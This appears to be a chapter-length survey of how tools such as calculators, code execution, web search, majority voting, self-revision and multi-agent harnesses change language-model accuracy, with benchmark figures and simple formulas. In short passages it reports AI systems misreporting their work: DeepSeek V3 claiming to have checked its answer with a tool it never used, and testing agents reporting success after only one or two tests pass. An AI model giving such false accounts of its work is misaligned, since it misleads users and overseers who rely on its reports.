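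In Toolformer, published in 2023, Schick and colleagues at Meta measured the effect of tools separately from the effect of training a model to use them. They started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and had it propose tool calls at many points in ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with these calls included. On a set of word problems called ASDiv, the original GPT-J scored 7.5 per cent. The trained model scored 14.8 per cent with its tools switched off and 40.4 per cent with them on. The calculator therefore accounted for about 26 points of the gain and the training by itself for about 7, but the model needed the training to call the calculator reliably.

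GSM8K no longer separates the best systems. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, puts frontier models above 95 per cent on it.

### Multiplication without tools in 2025 and 2026

The most recent detailed comparison is in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026). Mohsenvand gave each model 120 multiplication problems, twenty at each of six lengths, and 100 long additions, and ran most of the tests on 31 October. The models in the table below could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including reasoning, and the published settings list no tools. The table shows how many of the twenty products at each length each model got exactly right.

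| Model, with reasoning | 4 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

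A model that gets 20 out of 20 answers right could still have a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The top four models also got every shorter product right, and a score of 120 out of 120 lowers that limit to about 2.5 per cent. The three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made mistakes only when adding numbers of 300 or 1,000 digits. The wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and looked just like correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

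Many of the weaker models' failures occurred because they ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Reasoning can make a very small model worse. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 8 of the 20 four-digit products right without reasoning, but none with it, because it ran out of tokens every time.

When models have to answer immediately, the results vary much more. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested thirteen models on 1,000 products of four-digit numbers, with reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt. GPT-5.2 got 33.2 per cent right, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0 and GPT-5.5 98.5. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 81.8 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer, although these tokens hold no information about the problem. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation, but Baherwani and colleagues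 found cases in another model where this can't be the whole explanation.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the numbers. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, answering directly, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126. Its first error was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. The same model can therefore score perfectly or poorly depending on how large the numbers in a test are.

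### How unaided arithmetic has improved

In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (November 2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o had trouble with four-digit multiplication and that the newer reasoning model o1 had trouble beyond nine digits. Two years later, four of Mohsenvand's models made no errors multiplying twenty-digit numbers.

In an informal test in 2025, *Are LLMs any good at mental math* (Anand) gave dozens of models the same few products. Of these models, 86 per cent could multiply 123 by 456, 66 per cent could multiply 1,234 by 5,678, and 10 per cent could multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234. A June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven products right in all five attempts. The test has only one product of each size, and numbers made of consecutive digits may well appear in training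 data. The 2025 scores of zero on the largest product are meaningless, because JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit result and the models were marked against a wrong answer.

Some of the improvement since 2024 comes from longer reasoning, which the models learned in post-training, but immediate answers have improved as well. Baherwani and colleagues found that accuracy on four-digit products rose by 65 percentage points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with no tools and no written reasoning. They caution that their results are not a ranking and that these two models' scores may reflect selection effects, because OpenAI's interface did not let them write the opening words of the reply. Scores also depend on how a model is run. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3 per cent through an outside provider and 90.6 per cent on the researchers' own machines. That 8.7-point difference makes small gains doubtful, but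 it is much smaller than the 65-point rise.

Progress has been uneven. GLM-5 scored 42.2 per cent, only about 11 points more than GLM-4.7, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, though selection effects are again a problem. A developer who relied on a model's unaided arithmetic would have to test each new model.

### What code execution adds and where it fails

Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution on the same long additions. Without code, its accuracy dropped well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, as it did for every other model they tested. With code, the model usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy stayed high. They tested only addition and plotted the results as curves, without giving averages. The best models already had perfect scores on the products in Mohsenvand's test, so code execution could hardly raise them, though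 the models would use far fewer reasoning tokens.

Even when it could run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro made some mistakes, either because it answered without running any or because it copied the result wrongly. With the 2021 calculator, the model could not make a copying error at the point of calculation, because the software wrote the digits directly into the model's text. In a modern harness, the result goes into the model's input, and the model has to reproduce it token by token.

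Sato suggests that a model may skip the tool for small multiplications because they look easy, or during a long task to save space in the context window. A model can also claim to have used a tool it never had. In the informal test above, DeepSeek V3 said it had checked its work with a "reliable computational tool".

Mohsenvand measured missed calls and wrong programs separately, using an unusual calculator. In it, ordinary software lays the problem out on a grid and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time. The model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the software records them and moves on. Only 2,446 views can occur, so Mohsenvand checked all of them. A computer-checked proof shows that a model which handles every view correctly will be right for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding software is correct. With this arrangement, the model solved all 220 problems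 in the comparison, up from 23 by itself. Before extra training, it handled only 12 of the 2,446 views correctly, so the software alone does not explain the gain.

In conversation, the model also has to call this calculator and tell it what to compute. Given four examples in the prompt, the original model made a call in 80.9 per cent of the cases that needed one. Further training raised this to 98.9 per cent. After that training, the model more often wrote the wrong computation than failed to call the calculator. It wrote the right computation for 98.3 per cent of expressions embedded in prose but only 92.8 per cent of word problems.

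Even with exact arithmetic, the trained model did worse on word problems overall than the original model. On 1,069 GSM8K problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development, it solved 49.1 per cent with the calculator available, while the original solved 54.9 per cent without it. Its score also fell on problems where it made no call, so Mohsenvand attributes the loss to weaker multi-step reasoning after the extra training. The 2021 examples also contain reasoning errors. Asked for the total weight of some schoolbooks, OpenAI's largest model doubled the combined weight of the French and English books instead of only the English one. The calculator correctly returned 7 × 2 = 14, but the final answer was 25 pounds instead of 17.

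### How a tool can hide a change in the model

These sources of error fit into a simple formula. Let c be the share of questions for which the model calls the tool, g the share of those calls that contain the right program, and u the share of correct results that the model then uses faithfully. Let a be the model's accuracy on the questions it answers without the tool. If a wrong program or a miscopied result always leads to a wrong answer, then

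product accuracy = c·g·u + (1 − c)·a.

If c is 0.95, g is 0.98, u is 0.99 and a is 0.30, the first term is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.922, and the second is 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.015. The product answers 93.7 per cent of questions correctly, although the model alone answers only 30 per cent correctly. If a new model doubles the unaided accuracy to 0.60 and everything else stays the same, the product's accuracy rises only to 95.2 per cent, because just one question in twenty depends on the model's unaided accuracy.

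Raising g from 0.98 to 1 would take the original product to 95.6 per cent, a slightly larger gain than doubling a would bring. But c, g and u also depend on the model, which has to make the call, write the program and copy the result. A new model could therefore improve the product noticeably by writing better programs, even if its unaided arithmetic stayed the same. If a model skips the tool mainly on easy questions, a, its accuracy on those questions, will be higher than its score on a no-tools test of the whole set.

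The formula also shows when a tool stops improving accuracy. With these numbers, the model correctly answers g times u, or 97.0 per cent, of the questions it sends to the tool. A model that reached 99 per cent unaided would do slightly worse with the tool, unless its programs and copying had also improved.

If each version of the product answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about one percentage point, so a gain from 93.7 to 95.2 per cent could easily be chance. With the tool switched off, 100 questions for each model would be enough to tell 30 per cent from 60.

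## Experiments with search and document retrieval

A search engine is less dependable than a Python interpreter. It may return nothing useful, or a page with outdated or false information, and the model has to determine which of these it received.

### Why a model's stored knowledge runs out

A model has no information about events after its training unless its input describes them. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) gives the example of a question about which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. The answer was in a single day's market report, published after the tested models had been trained.

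Models can also lack older facts, because they learn a fact less reliably from one page of training text than from thousands. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, uses two kinds of question that are hard to answer without search. Some are about obscure people or things, and others require several facts in succession, so a single missing fact is enough to prevent a correct answer.

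According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking was tested without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 55 per cent correctly and 40 per cent wrongly, so it declined to answer only about 5 per cent.

Models may be most likely to hallucinate about facts they have only partly learned. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models guessed more often about the real items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real item leaves enough of a trace in the weights to prompt a guess.

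### Retrieval step by step

The usual remedy is retrieval. Lewis and colleagues described the basic method in 2020 and called it retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot, "When do I have to give my laptop back after I quit?", and the answer is somewhere in a long staff handbook.

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the handbook into passages, often a few hundred words each. Passages that are too long cover several topics and match no question well, while passages that are too short may separate a rule from its exceptions.

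An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When the question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the software ranks the passages by how close their vectors are in direction to the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, q·p / (|q||p|), where q is the question's vector and p is the passage's.

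With vectors of only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), a passage on returning equipment (0.8, 0.6), and a passage on parking (1, 0). Each has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the equipment passage and 0.6 for the parking passage. The equipment passage might read "Departing staff must return all devices within 14 days". It shares no words with the question, so a search for matching words would miss it.

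Many systems then rerank the best matches. The embedding model summarises each passage in a vector without access to the question, whereas a reranker processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. Reranking a whole library would be too slow, so the software might rerank only the top fifty passages.

Finally, the harness labels the best few passages, adds them to the model's input, and instructs the model to cite the labels in its answer. The software turns these labels into links. The model generates labels the same way it generates any other text, so a citation does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

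Fan and colleagues check citations with a program that contains most of this pipeline. It downloads web pages and PDFs, splits them into blocks, ranks the blocks with an OpenAI embedding model, and passes on about 1,500 words of the best matches.

A formula like the one for the calculator shows how the steps combine. Let f be the chance that the software finds the right passage, r the chance that the model then reads it correctly, and a the chance that the model is right when the passage is missing. Then

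accuracy = f·r + (1 − f)·a.

If f is 0.90, r is 0.95 and a is 0.30, accuracy is 0.855 + 0.030, or 88.5 per cent. A model that read passages correctly 99 per cent of the time would raise this to 92.1 per cent with the same search software.

The formula holds only if a failed search does no harm. If irrelevant passages mislead the model, and it answers only 10 per cent of questions correctly when the right passage is missing, overall accuracy falls to 86.5 per cent. As with the calculator, search can also lower accuracy if the model answers the same questions more accurately from memory than from the correct passage.

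### Models that run their own searches

The basic pipeline searches once, using the user's own words. This fails on a question such as "Who is the mayor of the town where this novelist was born?", which needs one search to find the town and another to find that town's mayor. Current chatbots usually let the model run its own searches, so it can revise a query after reading the results.

*LongSearchEval* (2026) gave different models the same search interface. The average number of searches per run ranged from 9.5 to 22 across models, and the amount of text the models read varied tenfold. Gathering more sources did not guarantee better answers, since Grok 4.20 returned the most web addresses but did not get the best scores.

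The model also has to identify which questions need a search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 per cent of the news questions and 1 per cent of the others. But the search rate depended partly on the wording. When a news question contained a date or a word like "recent", the models searched 98 to 99 per cent of the time. Without such a cue, the rate fell to 77 per cent for Grok 4 Fast and 82 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

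Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the news questions (20 per cent) and got 38 of them right. On most of the others it chose "not enough information", although its search tool could have found the information.

### What search adds when the model stays the same

On the same news questions, search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 37 to 83 per cent and Grok 4 Fast's from 24 to 83. Mistral Small, which rarely searched, rose from 39 to 42. GPT-5 mini's result isolates the effect of search best, because Pathirage and Srijomkwan accidentally sent different instructions to some of the other models when search was on. The scores without search overstate what the models remembered, since some questions were easy to guess from the options. Some of the official answers were also wrong, which limits how high any score could go.

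OpenAI's system card makes it possible to compare the effect of search with the effect of a newer model. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3, on questions from two public tests. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or about particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. The table shows the percentage of each model's factual claims that were wrong, without and with browsing.

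| Test | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| FActScore | 24.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

On the biographies, browsing cut each model's errors by about three quarters. Replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking cut errors by more than four fifths, with or without browsing. On all three sets of questions, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing. However, the developer was testing its own models, and o3, one of the models tested, did the grading by checking claims against the web.

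The results on SimpleQA were the opposite. Without web access, the newer model, gpt-5-thinking, scored almost the same as o3, at 55 per cent against 54. With web search, gpt-5-thinking scored 95.1 per cent, according to Fan and colleagues. That is close to the maximum, because about 3 per cent of the test's answers are probably wrong. One likely reason SimpleQA differs is that a model can make a biography more accurate by leaving out uncertain details, while a SimpleQA question requires one particular detail.

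The model still matters when every version can search. With browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 12.7 per cent of o3's claims and 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's, using prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. The automatic grader agreed with human checkers on only 75 per cent of claims, though OpenAI says that when they disagreed, the grader had usually caught a real error that the humans missed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, again with search on, responses with errors were 30 per cent less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1.

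*HalluHard* is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. A simulated user follows each with two more questions, and the model is told to cite sources for its claims. For law, research and medicine, a program samples the claims and checks whether each cited source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains any invented package or function.

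Search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent, and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. The benefit depended heavily on the subject. With search, Opus's rate fell from 84.0 to 29.6 per cent on research questions but rose from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent on programming, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate rose slightly on law.

Search was much better at preventing invented references than unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of bad references from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but its rate of claims that the source did not support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Checking only that each cited paper exists would miss most of the unsupported claims.

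### Questions on which search adds little

Search helps most on tests of recent or obscure facts, but people often ask about other things. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used questions that real users had asked chatbots, such as whether the lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode. On the factual questions, search barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy score, from 0.890 to 0.896, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly, from 0.867 to 0.916. The scoring program also relied on web searches and a language model, so some of the remaining errors may be scoring mistakes.

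Other tests show small gains for strong models. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of knowledge across academic disciplines, search added 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points to the scores of five frontier models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) measured how well models detect and correct false statements. Search helped weaker models more than stronger ones, but some weak models with search still did worse than the best models without it.

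In one small experiment, search made some models less accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate statistics on topics including health and personality, with up to five searches per question. Search more than doubled Claude Sonnet's median error and raised Gemini Pro's by 77 per cent. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at the low reasoning setting used, seemed to improve, but the change could have been chance. The retrieval formula predicts this pattern when a model's own estimate is better than the one it gets from the pages it finds.

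The effect of search is also harder to isolate than that of a calculator, because the web changes daily and may contain the answers to a published test. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks, has an unusually careful design. Five current models attempt every task eight times with search and eight times without, under the same budgets and with prompts that differ only in the part about web access. The search tool uses a fixed copy of the web from 1 October 2026. In a follow-up, two of the models are told to research prior work before writing code, and a control group gets the same instruction without web access. This comparison separates the effect of the web from the effect of being told to do research.

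### Audits of news answers

Ablations can isolate the effect of search, but they do not measure how often a finished product misleads its users. The product also has its own system prompt and way of showing sources, and it may have a router. In an audit, researchers ask the product questions as a user would and score the responses. This tests all these parts together, so the results usually do not show whether an error came from the model or the search engine.

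The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists scored more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

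AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31 per cent had serious problems with sources. Major inaccuracies, including invented or outdated details, appeared in 20 per cent, so the 45 per cent figure is not a rate of false answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing.

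The sourcing problems included invented links, claims that nobody could verify, and credit given to the wrong publisher, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC. The EBU and BBC also found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but caution against directly comparing the two studies' overall results.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citation errors are easier to see in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, because researchers can compare each statement with the pages it cites. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. They collected 7,583 summaries, broke them into about 98,000 claims, and had a program check each claim against the full text of the cited pages.

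The program found no support for 11.0 per cent of the claims. For 7.0 per cent of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. A cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7 per cent of cases, and the cited pages disagreed with each other in 1.4 per cent.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which some summaries cited. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check. The rate does not measure how many claims are false, since unsupported claims can be true and the pages themselves can be wrong.

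Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites was only weakly related to whether the summary represented them accurately, so better sources would not necessarily prevent misrepresentation. The cited sites were more credible on average than the full first page of ordinary search results, but slightly less credible than the top three links.

Many statements in medical AI Overviews have no citation that anyone can check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of these summaries, identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 against a cited page. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

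### False claims repeated from the web

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat claims it has shown to be false. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

Much of this rise came from chatbots answering questions they would once have refused. According to NewsGuard's account in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. If every answer either repeated or rejected the false claim, the share of prompts that got a sound answer also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. Excluding refusals, the share of responses containing false claims rose from about 26 to 35 per cent.

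Over the same year, many of the chatbots gained access to the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that this and the drop in refusals made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to spread more falsehoods. The audit cannot separate the effects of these two changes from each other or from the effects of changes to the models. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, yet according to The Decoder it rejected every false claim in 2024 and repeated almost half of them in 2025. Gaining web access cannot explain that decline, though a change in the pages it found might.

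In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28 per cent for eleven chatbots, based on ten false claims. The claims change between audits, so a drop of a few points may only mean that the new claims were easier to refute.

A later test compared chatbots with ordinary search. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose fifteen false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access each answered all thirty questions in July.

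About three quarters of the answers debunked the story. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the false premise or give an accurate answer at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. One answer from Meta AI failed because its warning came only in the sixth paragraph, after it had attributed the false story to a real French magazine.

NPR also compared how often each kind of product failed to challenge a false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. A search engine counted as failing if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the failed responses gave useful context. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so the failure rate is a poor guide to everyday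 use.

Poor sources probably caused some of the failures. Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. NPR also describes research by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If only propagandists have written about an event, a model can find the most relevant page, read it correctly, cite it accurately and still give a false answer.

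Chatbots can repeat misinformation even after a correction has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after it had published articles on those images and claims.

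## Experiments with repeated attempts, voting and checking

Code execution and search give the model information it did not have. A harness can also call the same model again on the same question, which adds computation but no new facts. Researchers have found that these repeated calls improve accuracy, but the gains have shrunk as models have improved.

### Majority voting from 2022 to 2026

Researchers usually call majority voting over a model's answers "self-consistency", the term Wang, Wei and colleagues used in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They gave a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, extracted the number after "The answer is" from each, and kept the most common number. They compared this with a single solution generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

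On the GSM8K word problems, the vote raised Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. The much smaller UL2-20B rose only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent, because voting helps little when a model rarely finds the right answer. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions with a higher probability under the model. This scored 74.1 per cent, no better than counting every vote equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

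Voting corrects far fewer answers from current frontier models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from practice versions of the American law school admission test. The frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 per cent of the questions. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option every time. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made none worse, a gain of 1.7 percentage points with five times as many calls. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35 to 45 per cent of the questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points. For one of them, voting corrected 98 answers but replaced 58 correct first answers with wrong ones.

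Reasoning seems to be one cause of this change. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), going from one sample to eight helped about three times as much without reasoning as with it. Reasoning left fewer errors for a vote to fix and made the remaining errors more alike. The paper also tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote.

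Voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) took 64 samples per question from small models and found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither the agreement among the first few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token could identify these problems in advance. Average accuracy may not fall, because voting also helps on easier questions. However, *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that in some set-ups average accuracy levelled off early and then declined at high sample counts.

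### Repeated attempts with a reliable check

A much larger gain is possible when software can recognise a right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and counted the problems for which at least one was right. One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to edit programs to fix real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. When it made 250 attempts at each, at least one passed the tests for 56 per cent of the problems. The best system of the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt.

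The experiment used the benchmark's own scoring tests to pick out the successful attempts. A programmer with a new bug report seldom has a test for the correct fix, so a product would have to choose among the 250 attempts on weaker evidence and would probably solve fewer than 56 per cent.

When such tests were available, extra attempts were also cheaper than a better model. In the same harness, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the problems for $10.80 in total. A single attempt solved 24.0 per cent for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7 per cent for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

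Brown and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without a check, using competition mathematics problems and the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The software then selected one answer, either by a vote or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. With the method that improved most over the same range, the share of problems where the selected answer was right rose from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

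Even a perfect check can find a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. On a set of programming-contest problems, drawing 10,000 samples raised the share that Gemma-2B solved from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent. No model in the Pythia family solved any of the problems. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the Pythia models' training data contained less code.

### Asking a model to correct itself

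A harness can also show a model its own answer and ask for a better one, instead of having it start again. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from this on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The software in those experiments compared each answer with the key and stopped asking for revisions as soon as the model was right, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one.

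Huang and colleagues removed the answer key and called the model three times per question, to answer, criticise the answer and answer again. A second round added two more calls. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. With the answer key, it had risen to 97.5. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have led the model to pick a different option.

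Other gains came from making up for a poor first prompt. In a writing task with a list of required words, a seven-call correction procedure from earlier work raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and the correction procedure lowered the score to 75.1.

A formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, helps explain why revision can hurt a good model. He derived it for agents that read one another's answers, but it works just as well for a model that revises its own. Suppose a round of revision corrects a share x of the wrong answers and spoils a share y of the right ones. An accuracy of p then becomes

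p(1 − y) + (1 − p)x,

which is higher than p only if p is below x/(x + y). If revision corrects 20 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones, the break-even point is 80 per cent. A model that starts at 60 per cent rises to 65, while a model that starts at 95 falls to about 91.

Tests and proof checkers provide two benefits that a second opinion from the same model does not. The harness can discard any revision that fails a test the earlier version passed, which keeps y close to zero and moves the break-even point close to 100 per cent. A failed test also gives the model new information, such as the input that produced a wrong output, which can raise x.

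The check still has to be thorough. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, recommends a separate agent whose only job is to test the main agent's work. It warns that such agents tend to report success after one or two tests pass, so their instructions should require them to run the full test suite.

Later research has narrowed Huang and colleagues' conclusion. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and let the models continue. Open-weight models, including some without training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors before finishing their responses. Planted errors may be easier for a model to spot than its own, because they don't come from its misconceptions.

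Developers can also train models to revise. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes a method called SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve correction over several turns. This improvement comes from changes to the model's weights. Without such training, revision can be a poor use of computation. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), repeated self-refinement scored below a single pass on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, even though it used more computation.

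### Dividing a research task among agents

A harness can also split a question into parts and give each part to a separate series of model calls. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how Claude's Research feature does this. A lead agent plans the work and writes a task for each of several subagents. Each subagent runs its own searches in its own context window and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents, and a final agent matches the report's claims to their sources. Anthropic says, as quoted by Willison (2025), that the lead agent starts three to five subagents at once and that early versions sometimes created 50 for a simple question.

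On Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic did not publish the two scores, so the rise could have been, for example, from 10 to 19 per cent or from 50 to 95. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents divided the companies among themselves and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

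Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 per cent.

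The 80 per cent figure depends on which set-ups Anthropic compared, so it does not show that the model hardly matters. If the set-ups varied widely in token use but had similar models, token use would explain most of the variation however important the model was. Anthropic also reports in the same post that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

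Anthropic was more cautious in a later guide for developers. It said multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and that some teams spent months building such systems before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well. It recommended using several agents mainly when irrelevant material would otherwise fill the context window, parts of a task can run in parallel, or different parts need different tools or instructions.

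### Comparisons at equal budget

If a group of agents uses several times as many tokens as a single agent, a higher score could come from how the agents divide the work or just from the extra computation. The comparison is fairer if both have the same token limit.

Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set and counted every answer it generated.

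| Method | Answers generated per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Vote | 9 | 88.2% |

Debate looks useful next to a single answer, but a plain vote over the same number of answers did better.

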